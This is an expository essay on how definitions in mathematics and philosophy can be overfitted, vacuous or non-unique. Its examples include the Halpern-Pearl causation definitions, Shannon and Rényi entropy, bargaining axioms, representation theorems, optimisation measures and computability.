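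McDermott expected that other fields had equally bad faults, and the same thing happens with mathematical definitions. Readers assume that a word has its usual implications without checking whether the formula supports them. An author who adjusts the formula to get a result but keeps the word makes this mistake more likely. Critics have made this complaint about a formula that alignment researchers named "power".

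In *Definitions, Definitions, Do We Need Them?*, Richard Lipton (2010) recalls asking someone what a correct sorting algorithm is. The answer was that its output must contain the same records, unaltered, with their keys in the right order. Suppose a clerk wants a list ordered by first name, with people who share a first name ordered by last name. The clerk sorts the records by last name, which gives Bob Jones, Alice Jones, Alice Smith, and then sorts the result by first name. The second sort can give Alice Smith, Alice Jones, Bob Jones, with the two Alices in the wrong order. Both sorts meet the definition, which doesn't require an algorithm to keep tied records in their existing order. Merge sort keeps that order, but quicksort doesn't. If the algorithm had been sold as having "property G0034" rather than as "correct", the clerk might have read the two conditions and noticed that they didn't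 cover ties.

One of Lipton's readers objected that anyone who wants tied items kept in their original order should ask for an algorithm that does that. The objection is fair, because the definition is fine for people who don't care about ties, and the clerk's mistake was to rely on the word "sorting".

A stronger reply is that the expectations attached to a name may need to change. Mathematicians defined a curve in a square as the path of a point that moves continuously, and Giuseppe Peano then found a curve that passes through every point of the square. Lipton concludes that the definition was not "correct" and suggests requiring the path to be smooth, which excludes Peano's example. Lakatos would have called this monster-barring. Another reader, Ryan Williams, pointed out that one could equally conclude that curves are stranger than people thought, and that it is often hard to tell which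 response is right. Topologists still call Peano's example a curve. Names also suggest which theorems to try, and mathematicians would lose that guidance if they gave names up altogether. McDermott's remedy of replacing a name with a meaningless one works better as a test of which conclusions still follow.

### Fitting the known cases

Philosophers often judge a definition by whether it gives the right answers in test cases. Suppose there are six cases, each with a yes or no answer. If a definition had nothing to do with the concept and its answers were like coin tosses, it would get all six right with probability 1/2⁶ = 1/64. Getting all six right would therefore be quite good evidence that the definition at least partly captured the concept.

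But suppose the author can adjust the definition after seeing the cases, for example by adding a clause or an exception. Each yes-or-no choice doubles the number of versions, so with k choices the probability that some version matches is at most 2ᵏ/64. This is at most 1/8 for three choices, but it can be 1 for six. If the choices can produce all 64 patterns, the author is certain to succeed, and success is no evidence that the definition captures anything. If they can produce all 128 patterns for seven cases, two versions fit the first six and disagree about the seventh.

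Philosophers of science know this as a problem about accommodation, which means building a theory to fit existing data rather than predicting new data. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting. A curve that passes through every point in a set of noisy measurements fits the noise as well as the trend, so it may predict the next measurement badly. With definitions, the noise is in people's judgements about the test cases. Some of these judgements may be mistaken or reflect something other than the concept, such as moral disapproval.

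Statisticians can guard against overfitting by penalising flexibility. *Model Selection* explains that the danger of overfitting grows with the number of hypotheses a model contains. It discusses the Akaike criterion, which corrects for this by subtracting the number of adjustable parameters from a measure of fit. Adding a clause to a definition usually carries no such penalty.

Another safeguard comes from Karl Popper, who thought that scientists should rescue a theory from contrary evidence only with a hypothesis that makes the theory more testable. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet should be, and found Neptune there in 1846. Making an exception to Newton's laws for Uranus would have been ad hoc, because it would have given them nothing new to look for. Adding "except whales" to a definition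 of "fish" is like making that exception, while requiring fish to be cold-blooded excludes manatees as well as whales.

An old case that the author didn't use in writing a definition is as good a test of it as a new one, although early writers commonly distinguished prediction from accommodation by time, as Dellsén (2025) notes in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation*. Readers therefore need to know which cases the author used. *State of the field*, a survey of work on prediction, quotes Gardner's view that lying about this would be "akin to fabricating experimental results".

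The best reply to the argument from flexibility comes from machine learning. *What is overfitting* (2021) cites Belkin's finding that a model can fit noisy training data exactly and still do well on new data. This is puzzling only if one expects simpler models to do better. So a definition flexible enough to fit any six cases might still be right about the seventh. But researchers judge whether such a model will do well by testing it on data they held back, not by its perfect fit to the training data. Someone writing a definition could likewise hold back a few cases to test it on.

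### Definitions that hardly anything satisfies

A theorem about everything of a certain kind is true if nothing of that kind exists. Each condition an author adds to a definition to make a theorem provable can only narrow what the theorem covers, and the proof will still work if the definition becomes vacuous, meaning that nothing interesting satisfies it.

Lipton gives the example of a "special prime", a prime p for which p + 2 and p + 4 are also prime. These three numbers leave different remainders when divided by 3, so one of them is a multiple of 3. The only prime multiple of 3 is 3 itself, so the numbers must be 3, 5 and 7, and 3 is the only special prime. Someone who didn't notice this could prove many theorems about special primes without realizing that they were all facts about the number 3.

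Lipton also tells a story about a student defending a thesis at Princeton. Mathematicians study functions that satisfy

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K·|x − y|^α

for some constant K and some α of at most 1. The student had studied the functions that satisfy this with α greater than 1, and had proved that many operations on them produce functions of the same class. A visiting professor asked for an example that wasn't constant. There are none. To see why, take two points a distance d apart and divide the interval between them into n equal steps. The function changes by at most K(d/n)^α in each step, and so by at most K·d^α/n^(α−1) in total. As n grows, this shrinks to zero, so the function has the same value at both points. The student's theorems were true, because adding two constant functions, for example, does produce a constant function.

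Lipton hopes that this is only an urban legend. One of his readers remembered hearing a milder version as a Princeton undergraduate in 1977. In that version, the thesis was an undergraduate one, and the committee thought it deserved a good grade.

Vacuity is the easiest of these faults to check for, since one interesting example rules it out. Proving that a definition is vacuous can also be a worthwhile result. The student's mistake was to miss the theorem that every function satisfying the condition with α greater than 1 is constant.

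### Three definitions of actual causation

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and its causes, as opposed to general facts such as that smoking causes lung cancer. Lawyers commonly use the but-for test: A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, forty years of discussion have cast doubt on any simple analysis of this type. In a standard problem case, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so otherwise, so the but-for test fails to count Suzy's throw as the cause.

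Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 to deal with such cases, and revised it in 2005. Halpern revised it again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), which compares all three versions. Each version describes a situation with variables and equations. For the bottle, the variables record whether Suzy throws, whether Billy throws, whether each rock hits, and whether the bottle shatters. Under the equations, Suzy's rock hits if she throws it, Billy's hits if he throws it and Suzy's doesn't hit, and the bottle shatters if either rock hits.

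In the 2001 version, A is a cause of B if it meets four conditions:

- A and B both happened.
- Necessity: there is a contingency, in which some other variables may have values they don't actually have, where B would not happen if A were different.
- Sufficiency: in the same contingency, B happens if A does, even if one resets any of the variables outside the contingency to their actual values.
- A has no superfluous parts. Without this condition, dropping a cigarette and sneezing would together be a cause of a fire.

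Suzy's throw is a cause because, in the contingency where Billy doesn't throw, the bottle shatters if and only if she throws. In the contingency where Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle shatters if and only if Billy throws, so necessity holds for his throw too. But Billy's rock did not actually hit. If one resets the variable for whether his rock hits to its actual value, the bottle stays intact even though he throws, so sufficiency fails.

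In 2003, Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a counterexample to the 2001 definition. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. In fact A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. The 2001 definition makes A's loading the gun a cause of the death, because the death depends on it in the contingency where B shoots and C doesn't. The 2005 version strengthens the sufficiency condition by requiring that the effect also happen when only some of the contingency's changes are made. If only C's action is changed, nobody shoots and the prisoner lives, so A's loading the gun is no longer a cause.

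As a side effect, this patch allowed a combination of events to be a cause. Under the 2001 definition, a cause is always a single event. Halpern and Pearl claimed in 2005 that this was still true, but Halpern later found a counterexample in which two optical scanners' readings together cause a candidate to win, although neither reading is a cause on its own.

Another problem needed more than a new clause in the definition. An assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the target survives. Most people would say that the antidote did not cause the survival. But the equations are the same as in a case where lightning strikes a forest and someone drops a match, and either alone would have started a fire. The target survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, just as the forest burns if there is lightning or a match. Most people count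 the lightning as a cause of the fire, so no definition that uses only the equations can give the usual answer in both cases.

In 2008 Halpern responded by ranking situations by how normal they are and allowing only contingencies at least as normal as what actually happened. In his sample ranking, coffee with neither poison nor antidote has rank 0, coffee with one of them has rank 1, and coffee with both has rank 2. This ranking doesn't support his conclusion that the antidote is not a cause. The actual situation, antidote without poison, has rank 1, and so does the contingency, poison without antidote, so the rule allows it. A rule that required the contingency to be strictly more normal would exclude it, but Halpern had rejected that rule because it would mean that nobody's vote is a cause of a 6–5 election result if all voting patterns are equally normal. Ranking poison as less normal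 than an antidote is reasonable and gives the usual answer, but it is a further choice.

### The 2015 version and the cases against it

The 2015 revision restricted contingencies to holding variables at their actual values. This makes the sufficiency condition unnecessary, since if A happens and everything else keeps its actual value, B happens as it actually did. Halpern's reason for the restriction was that people who blame Suzy and not Billy point out that her rock actually hit and his didn't. If we hold Billy's rock at "didn't hit" and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives.

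The 2015 version gives better answers in several cases. Suppose a lamp lights if at least two of three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, are in the same position. Switch A is at 1 and the others are at −1. Under the earlier versions, A's position is a cause of the lamp's lighting, because it would make a difference if one of the other switches were at 1. Or suppose a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. Under the earlier versions, if a third candidate stands and gets no votes, the two people who voted against the winner become causes of the victory. The 2015 version has neither consequence.

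The new version also has drawbacks. Under it, neither the lightning nor the match is a cause of the forest fire; only the two together are. Halpern answers that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in the new version. But the antidote is then also part of a cause, so he still needs normality to exclude it.

The 2015 version also conflicts with intuition about a vote on a ranch. If the first two of five people agree, their choice wins. If the other four all vote against the first, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go on a round-up and the other three vote to stay by the campfire, so the group goes on the round-up. Halpern's intuition is that the first two votes are both causes, but in the 2015 version only the first is a cause by itself. Changing the second or the third vote alone makes no difference, but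 changing both leaves the decision to the majority, who choose the campfire. The second vote is therefore part of a cause, and oddly so is the third, which was against the round-up.

Rosenberg and Glymour give a more troubling example in *Actual Causality*, their review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name. A gang leader orders a henchman to join him in shooting someone. The henchman shoots if and only if the leader does. Both shoot, and either shot alone would have killed the victim. Under the 2015 version of the definition, the leader's shot is the only cause of the death, and the henchman's shot is not even part of a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result "morally intolerable". Under the earlier versions, the henchman's shot is a cause, because one can consider the contingency in which the leader doesn't shoot.

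The table gives the results without any ranking by normality.

| Possible cause | Usual judgement | 2001 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Billy's throw | no | no | no | no |
| Loading the gun that B didn't fire | no | yes | no | no |
| Lightning, when a match also fell | yes | yes | yes | part of a cause |
| Antidote, when there was no poison | no | yes | yes | part of a cause |
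| Position of switch A | no | yes | yes | no |
| Second vote on the ranch | yes | yes | yes | part of a cause |
| Henchman's shot | yes | yes | yes | no |

Rosenberg and Glymour argue that adding normality doesn't fix the definition. Halpern's book proposes several ways of adding it, each meant to handle a case that the previous one failed on. Under the first, Suzy's throw may no longer count as a cause, because the contingency requires Billy, who is a good shot, to throw and miss. Halpern replies that this is not so abnormal. Rosenberg and Glymour think he says so only because he needs it to be true, and they describe the result as an imperfect definition with "a set of ad hoc corrections, none of them satisfactory".

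In *Actual causation: a stone soup essay* (2010), Clark Glymour and colleagues, who devised the ranch vote, had made the more general objection that philosophers were testing definitions on a tiny fraction of the possible cases. A rough count supports them. Five people can vote yes or no in 32 ways, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, rules for turning their votes into a yes or no outcome. Pairing each rule with each way the votes could go gives about 137 billion cases. Many of these differ only in who is called the first voter or which option is called "yes", but at least 17 million different cases remain. A definition's success on the few cases philosophers thought of is weak evidence that it handles the rest, especially if they revised it to fit those few.

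### Halpern's defence

Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is right, and writes that "the best we can hope to do is to show that it is useful". He proves that all three versions count every but-for cause as a cause, and that determining whether something is a cause is computationally easier under the 2015 version. He thinks the long history of counterexamples is a reason to keep studying the range of cases. Other researchers have continued to refine Pearl's approach, and Hitchcock (2021) lists fifteen such works and calls the list incomplete. Some have adopted Halpern's revision. *A Dynamical View of the Question of Why* (2024) concentrates on the 2015 version because that version responds to the limitations of the earlier ones.

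The 2015 change is also better than the word "patch" suggests. It made the definition simpler and stricter, and the reason given for it applies to cases other than the gun. The new definition left less room for adjustment, so the henchman example could count against it.

The trouble is that choices outside the definition can still be adjusted. Halpern gets the answer he wants about the ranch by adding variables that record which of the three voting rules decided the matter. If the variable for "the first person stood alone" is held at its actual value, meaning that rule wasn't in use, then changing the second vote leaves the decision to the majority, and the group stays by the campfire. He considers this sensitivity to the choice of variables a feature, since the choice shows what the modeller cares about. But someone who is allowed to add variables or change the normality ranking after hearing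 the case can often get the answer they wanted.

How much this matters depends on how the definition is used. Rosenberg and Glymour accept that the 2015 version handles some mechanical cases well. If a faulty component forces a second one to fail and either failure would stop the machine, an engineer should replace the first. This case has the same structure as the gang example, and here it is correct to name only the first component as the cause. Engineers can usually agree on the variables before they look for the fault, but the two sides in a court case may not. Halpern acknowledges that disputes about causes are often disputes about the model, which his definition can describe but not settle.

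## Desiderata that single out one definition

Halpern doubts that anyone can argue convincingly that a definition of causation is right. For some other concepts, one can try to do so by listing the properties that any acceptable definition must have, called desiderata, and proving that exactly one definition has them all. Such a result is called a characterisation theorem. It answers the complaint that rival definitions would have done equally well, because every rival lacks at least one of the desiderata. No such theorem supported squared correlation, which is why Wentworth could produce so many rivals that met the same three requirements.

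Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, recommends this method in *Math That Clicks*. He credits Andrew Critch with making the essay's main idea explicit to him. Turner imagines someone who defines the information that an observation o gives about a hypothesis h as P(h | o) − P(h), the increase in h's probability. This definition fits familiar cases, such as learning a friend's address. But when astronomers found that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory, they learned something that made the theory less probable. If its probability fell from 0.95 to 0.6, the formula gives −0.35, as if they had lost information.

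Turner thinks the mistake was to work only from the concept to the formula, which makes it easy to stop at the examples one started with. He also wants to work from the formula back to the concept, by replacing every suggestive name in the formula with gibberish and showing it to someone who already knows the concept. If the formula is right, that person should recognise the concept. With this formula, they would see only somebody becoming more confident.

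Recognition is a useful check, but it can miss important details. One of Turner's examples of a successful match is the contraction, a function that "brings points closer together". A reader objected that a contraction must shrink every distance by at least some fixed factor. The function f(x) = √(x² + 1) brings any two numbers closer together, but for large numbers the shrinkage can be arbitrarily slight. The best-known theorem about contractions says that, in a suitable space, each has a point that it doesn't move. This function has none, since √(x² + 1) is always greater than x. Someone who saw the definition would probably think of things getting closer together, and might not notice why the fixed factor was there.

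A characterisation theorem is a stricter check. Turner's desiderata for information are that you expect to learn less when you are surer of the outcome, that information is never negative, that a totally predictable event gives none, and that the information from independent events adds up. If only one formula satisfies them, we can judge whether it formalises the right thing by asking whether we really need these desiderata and whether we have stated them correctly. People who disagree about the formula can then find the requirement they disagree about. Turner concedes that we can't always prove that only one formula fits.

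### Shannon's conditions for entropy

Shannon gave the standard example in 1948. Let H(p₁, …, pₙ) be a measure of how uncertain we are about which of n outcomes will happen. He imposed three conditions:

- Continuity: H is a continuous function of the probabilities, so it never jumps.
- Growth: if all n outcomes are equally likely, H increases with n.
- Grouping: if we break a choice into two successive choices, H for the whole is H for the first choice plus H for the second, weighted by how often we have to make the second.

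Suppose the outcomes A, B and C have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. We can toss a coin to decide between A and the other two, and toss again to decide between B and C if we need to. Half the time we need to, so grouping requires that

H(1/2, 1/4, 1/4) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½H(1/2, 1/2).

If a fair coin has 1 bit of uncertainty, this choice has 1.5.

The general proof uses the same idea. Let L(n) be the value of H for n equally likely outcomes. Choosing among mn outcomes amounts to choosing one of m groups and then one of its n members, so L(mn) = L(m) + L(n). The only increasing functions with this property are multiples of the logarithm. Rational probabilities come from grouping equally likely outcomes. For example, four outcomes in groups of two, one and one give L(4) = H(1/2, 1/4, 1/4) + ½L(2), or 2 = 1.5 + 0.5. Continuity extends the argument to irrational probabilities. The result is H =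 −K Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where the constant K only sets the unit.

Shannon considered this theorem unnecessary for his theory. He included it mainly to make his definitions plausible, and expected their consequences to provide the real justification. That was sensible, because the proof relies mostly on grouping, which is the easiest of the three conditions to question. One can ask why we should weight the second choice by its probability and not in some other way.

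### What additivity leaves open

A natural weaker condition is additivity: the uncertainty of two independent experiments together is the sum of their separate uncertainties. Rényi, in *On Measures of Entropy and Information*, pointed out that this is "much weaker" than grouping, and that a whole family of measures satisfies it. The entropy of order α is

H_α = 1/(1 − α) · log₂ Σ pᵢ^α.

For independent experiments, the sum for the pair is the product of the two separate sums, and the logarithm turns that product into an addition. Cook (2018), in *Rényi Entropy*, explains that at α = 1 and α = ∞ the formula stands for its limit. The limit at 1 is Shannon entropy. These are the values for probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4:

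| Order | Name | Value in bits | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hartley entropy | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 | how many outcomes are possible |
| 1 | Shannon entropy | 1.5 | average length of the best code |
| 2 | collision entropy | −log₂(3/8) ≈ 1.415 | how unlikely two independent draws are to match |
| ∞ | min-entropy | −log₂(1/2) = 1 | how hard the outcome is to guess in one try |

The differences are small here but can be large. Suppose half of a bank's customers use the same password, and each of the others picks one at random from 2⁴⁰ possibilities. The Shannon entropy of a customer's password is 21 bits, which is the right measure for someone who has to store many passwords compactly. The collision entropy is about 2 bits, because two customers have the same password about a quarter of the time. The min-entropy is 1 bit, because a thief who tries the popular password first gets into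 half the accounts. A bank that judged its security by the Shannon entropy would seriously overestimate it.

In Rényi's analysis, the freedom lies in how to average the information from single outcomes. Additivity, continuity and the choice of unit fix the information from an outcome of probability p at −log₂ p, which is 1, 2 and 2 bits for A, B and C. The ordinary average, weighted by probability, is 1.5 bits. For order 2, one converts each number s to 2⁻ˢ, averages the results in the same way to get 3/8, and converts back to get 1.415 bits. According to Aczél (1984), in *Measuring information beyond communication theory*, Shannon's and Rényi's entropies are the only additive measures that are averages of this general kind, under a mild further condition. Other additive measures are not averages of this kind. One example is the measure halfway between Shannon entropy and min-entropy, which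 gives 1.25 bits.

Turner's informal list has the same gap. Applied to single outcomes, it leads to −log p, up to the choice of unit. But if it is about uncertainty over a range of outcomes, Rényi's entropies of every positive order also satisfy it.

Another desideratum that might close the gap is subadditivity, which Aczél discusses. It requires that two experiments together never give more information than the sum of what each gives separately. Suppose a machine has two parts. On half of all days neither fails, on a quarter only the first fails, and on a quarter only the second fails. The Shannon entropy is 0.811 bits for each part and 1.5 for both together, less than the total of 1.623. The collision entropy is 0.678 for each part but 1.415 for both, more than the total of 1.356. Min-entropy also violates subadditivity, with 0.415 for each part and 1 for both.

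Subadditivity is a reasonable requirement for a measure of information, but not for min-entropy, which measures how hard something is to guess. The best guess about either part of the machine is that it is working, which is right three-quarters of the time. If the parts were independent, both guesses would be right 9/16 of the time, but they are both right only half the time. The state of the whole machine is therefore harder to guess than it would be if the parts were independent. Grouping is similarly suited to a particular use, coding, because the average length of a message is an ordinary average.

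### Desiderata written to fit a formula

Someone who has already chosen a formula can choose desiderata that only that formula meets. An extreme example is "the measure must equal the squared correlation". Nobody would accept that desideratum, but a list of less obvious properties can also single out the formula.

Aczél complained that this was common in his field. He thought characterisation theorems useful because researchers can use them to decide which properties to check when an unfamiliar quantity turns up in a new application. He thought it best when a measure came from an applied problem and then turned out to have interesting properties that characterised it. He also found it acceptable to weaken some natural properties and find every measure that satisfies the weaker versions. But he wrote that many authors put extra parameters into a known formula "almost at random", worked out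 the properties of the result, and then proved that those properties characterised it.

He gives an example of a property that nobody would have asked for in advance. One family of generalised entropies includes the measure 2(1 − Σ pᵢ²). A fair coin scores 1, but two independent fair coins score 1.5. For independent experiments P and Q, the measure obeys the rule

H(PQ) = H(P) + H(Q) − ½H(P)H(Q).

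Rules of this form, together with a condition on the shape of the formula, characterise the family. Aczél could see "no natural interpretation" of these rules. He still thought the family might be useful, partly because researchers had applied it to pattern recognition. If so, the support for the family comes from those applications, and the uniqueness theorem adds little to it.

A case is harder to judge when every desideratum on two competing lists looks reasonable. Suppose Ann and Ben can share two litres of milk if they agree how to divide it, and get nothing otherwise. Each values every litre equally, but Ben's jug holds only one litre. If Ann gets x litres and Ben gets y, the feasible agreements are those with x ≥ 0, 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 and x + y ≤ 2. The disagreement point is (0, 0).

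Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, studied problems of this kind. A solution is a rule that picks one agreement for every such problem, and his theorem uses four axioms:

- Efficiency: no other feasible agreement would make one person better off without making the other worse off.
- Symmetry: if the two people are in identical positions, they get the same.
- Scale invariance: the agreement doesn't depend on the units or zero points of the two utility scales.
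- Independence: if some agreements become unavailable, but the chosen one doesn't, the choice stays the same.

These axioms settle the example. If Ben had a bigger jug, he and Ann would be in identical positions, so symmetry and efficiency would give them a litre each. That agreement is still feasible with the small jug, so by independence the answer remains (1, 1). In general, the only rule that satisfies all four axioms is to maximise the product of the two people's gains.

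Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced independence with monotonicity. They proved that exactly one solution satisfies these four axioms, and it differs from Nash's. Monotonicity requires that if more agreements become feasible, and the most that one person could get stays the same, the other person must not end up with less. Their solution gives both people the same fraction of the most they could get, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Ann could get at most 2 litres and Ben at most 1, and the solution gives them (4/3, 2/3), two-thirds of each person's maximum.

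We can derive this from the axioms by measuring Ben's share in half-litres, so that each person's maximum is 2. A smaller problem whose feasible set has corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (4/3, 4/3) and (0, 2) is symmetric, so its answer is (4/3, 4/3). Every agreement in it is feasible in the actual problem, and the maxima are the same, so by monotonicity neither person may get less than 4/3 in the actual problem. There isn't enough milk for either to get more. Ben's 4/3 half-litres is 2/3 of a litre.

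Monotonicity is a natural requirement. Suppose the feasible set has corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (3/4, 3/4) and (0, 1). Nash's solution gives each person 0.75. Now suppose more agreements become feasible, and the corners are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.7) and (0, 1). The product of the gains is now greatest at (1, 0.7), so the second person loses 0.05, although every old agreement is still available and each person's maximum is unchanged. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives both people about 0.77 in the larger set, but it violates independence. With a big jug, it would give Ann and Ben a litre each. With a smaller jug, it selects a different agreement, even though Ben can still carry his litre.

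*Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* states that, given the shared axioms, independence leads only to Nash's solution and monotonicity only to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The two theorems therefore show exactly where the disagreement lies, as Turner hoped, but do not resolve it. Adopting monotonicity instead of independence gives Ann a third of a litre more milk and Ben a third of a litre less, so if either of them proposes an axiom after looking at the milk, the other has reason to be suspicious. An arbitrator who has to choose a rule before knowing the cases is better placed to ask which axiom suits the purpose.

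Changing the other axioms may make less difference than one would expect. Roth's *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (1977) showed that Nash's solution is still the only one that satisfies the axioms when efficiency is replaced by the requirement that both people gain from the agreement. A critic who thinks real bargainers are often inefficient therefore can't avoid Nash's solution by dropping efficiency alone. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution can also be derived from more than one list of axioms. Rachmilevitch's *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* (2010) replaced their monotonicity axiom with a restricted form of Nash's independence and a condition on how the solution responds to changes in the disagreement point.

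### Do preferences define beliefs?

In decision theory, some philosophers use uniqueness theorems to say what belief and desire are. If you don't care whether you win £10 when it rains or £10 when a fair coin lands heads, it is natural to say that you give rain a probability of ½. A representation theorem generalises this. If a person's preferences satisfy certain constraints, such as preferring A to C whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, then there is exactly one probability function, and one utility function apart from the choice of zero and unit, for which the person always prefers the option with higher expected utility. These philosophers take the two functions to be the person's degrees of belief and utilities.

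Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that this uniqueness depends on assuming the expected-utility rule. If every probability p is replaced with b = 9p + 1, the new values run from 1 to 10. For a fair coin, heads and tails each get 5.5. These add up to 11, but a certainty gets 10, so b is not a probability function. However, if one subtracts 1 from each b before multiplying by the utilities, every option scores nine times its expected utility, so the ranking of options is the same. A person's preferences therefore cannot show whether their degrees of belief are p or b. One could reasonably reply that b is merely p on another scale, as Fahrenheit is Celsius on another scale, but then the theorist's choice of scale is part of the reason why the beliefs obey the laws of probability.

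Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, make the more basic objection that someone can be represented as maximising expected utility without actually doing so. They point out that we can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller, though it isn't one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and knows how to do it, but he still prefers the action that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him the beliefs and desires he had before the blow.

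Calling such a mind impossible requires a further assumption about how beliefs, desires and preferences are connected, which the theorem doesn't supply. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this assumption faces a dilemma. If it is an empirical claim about people, the evidence is against it. People give in to temptations they know are bad for them, and someone who is sure cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room to avoid one. If it is true by stipulation, the theorem is about quantities that may have little to do with belief and desire as we ordinarily understand them, which is Strawson's complaint about changing the subject.

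How much this matters depends on what one wants from the theorem. An economist who needs only a compact summary of someone's choices can use the two functions without claiming that they describe a mind. The gap is serious for a philosopher who wants to show that people ought to maximise expected utility, because Holmes's preferences satisfy all the constraints even though he acts against his own desires. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) instead starts with probabilities and utilities and derives preferences from them, using the principle of dominance, which is roughly that one should prefer an option that turns out better whatever happens.

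### Lists that nothing satisfies

A list of desiderata may also turn out to have no solution. *Optimisation Measures* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to do for optimisation what Shannon had done for information. It compares the probabilities of various outcomes by default with their probabilities after somebody acts, and looks for a number that measures how much the action optimised a given utility function. The formal requirements are as follows:

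- Continuity: the number is a continuous function of the probabilities and utilities.
- Scale: multiplying all utilities by a positive constant changes nothing.
- Translation: adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing.
- Zero: if expected utility stays the same, the number is 0.
- Monotonicity: an action that leads to higher expected utility gets a higher number.
- Averaging: an action that leads to a random mixture of two results gets the average of their numbers.

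There is also an informal requirement that the measure be interesting and not weird. In particular, it shouldn't just be expected utility again.

The post's main result is that any measure meeting the six formal requirements is the change in expected utility, expressed in some unit that can depend on the default probabilities and the utility function. For example, the unit could be the gap between the best and worst outcomes. If utilities run from 0 to 10 and an action raises expected utility from 5 to 8, it scores 0.3. But adding an outcome that never happens and has a utility of −90 reduces the score to 0.03, which is surely weird. The post calls the result "moderately strong evidence" that the informal requirement must fail, but doesn't claim a strict proof that every such measure is uninteresting, since a subtler unit might help.

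Taken literally, even the six formal requirements contradict one another. Under the scale requirement, multiplying any utility function by ½, ¼, and so on leaves an action's score unchanged. But these scaled functions approach the utility function that is 0 everywhere, so by continuity the score must approach the score for that function, which the zero requirement sets at 0. Every action therefore scores 0, which violates monotonicity. The main result needs a further restriction to avoid this contradiction, and it is reasonable to exclude people who are indifferent between all outcomes.

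Scott Garrabrant's proposal drops averaging and instead measures how much an action disturbs the world by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new probabilities from the default ones. The amount of optimisation is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved a result at least as good. If there is one good outcome and one bad one, each with a default probability of ½, raising the chance of the good outcome to ¾ scores about 0.21 bits. The post describes this measure as interesting and "not obviously weird". But making the good outcome certain scores infinity, even if it was already 99% likely, because the divergence is infinite whenever an action rules out something that was possible by default.

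Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier measure violates monotonicity. It scores an outcome by how improbable it was, by default, to get an outcome at least that good. Suppose three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely by default. An agent that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores log₂(3/2), about 0.58 bits. An agent that gets the best or the worst outcome with equal probability has an expected utility of only 2, but scores about 0.79 bits on average.

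Whether this counts against Yudkowsky's measure depends on whether monotonicity belonged on the list. One reader of the post doubted that it did. For someone who wants to maximise income, getting away with an armed robbery may bring in less money than a menial job, but the reader saw no reason why it should take less optimisation. A reply suggested that perhaps only useful optimisation should count. If the robbery is harder but the job pays better, a single number cannot rank them by both difficulty and usefulness.

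## Independent definitions that agree, and other signs of naturalness

Some evidence for a definition doesn't depend on choosing a list of desiderata, a choice that no uniqueness theorem can settle. If people start from different ideas and reach definitions that cover the same things, the result is less likely to be an accident of any one approach. The standard example is computability.

### What a clerk can calculate

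In the 1930s logicians wanted to know whether any method could decide which formulas of a basic system of logic are provable. Proving that no such method exists requires a definition of "method". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a method in this sense consists of finitely many exact instructions that a person with pencil and paper could follow to a result in finitely many steps, without any insight or ingenuity. This informal concept was fairly clear, but it relied on the word "insight", which is not a mathematical term.

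Alonzo Church offered two definitions of a calculable function in 1936. One covers λ-definable functions, whose values can be found by repeatedly substituting symbols, and the other covers recursive functions, whose values follow from certain systems of equations. Alan Turing, working independently, described an idealised clerk as a machine that reads a tape one square at a time, with a finite table determining what it writes and which way it moves. Church and Stephen Kleene proved that Church's two definitions cover the same functions, and Turing proved that his machines compute exactly those functions. Later proposals have led to the same class.

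Chen (2026), in *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1*, collects cases in which mathematicians treat agreement between independent definitions as evidence. Kleene thought such agreement was a strong indication that the class of functions they defined was fundamental. The agreement also surprised the people involved. Church had nearly convinced himself that not even subtracting 1 was λ-definable when Kleene worked out how to do it, so Church had not built his system to cover every calculation.

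Agreement between definitions was not enough to convince Kurt Gödel. He called Church's proposal to use λ-definability "thoroughly unsatisfactory". In 1934 he gave the definition by equations, though he wasn't convinced that it covered everything computable, and Church and Kleene then proved it equivalent to λ-definability. According to Kleene, Gödel seems to have accepted Church's claim only after he saw Turing's analysis. He was apparently persuaded by its argument about what a clerk can do, which the equivalence proof didn't supply. Emil Post, who devised a machine similar to Turing's, complained that by presenting the claim as a definition Church "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

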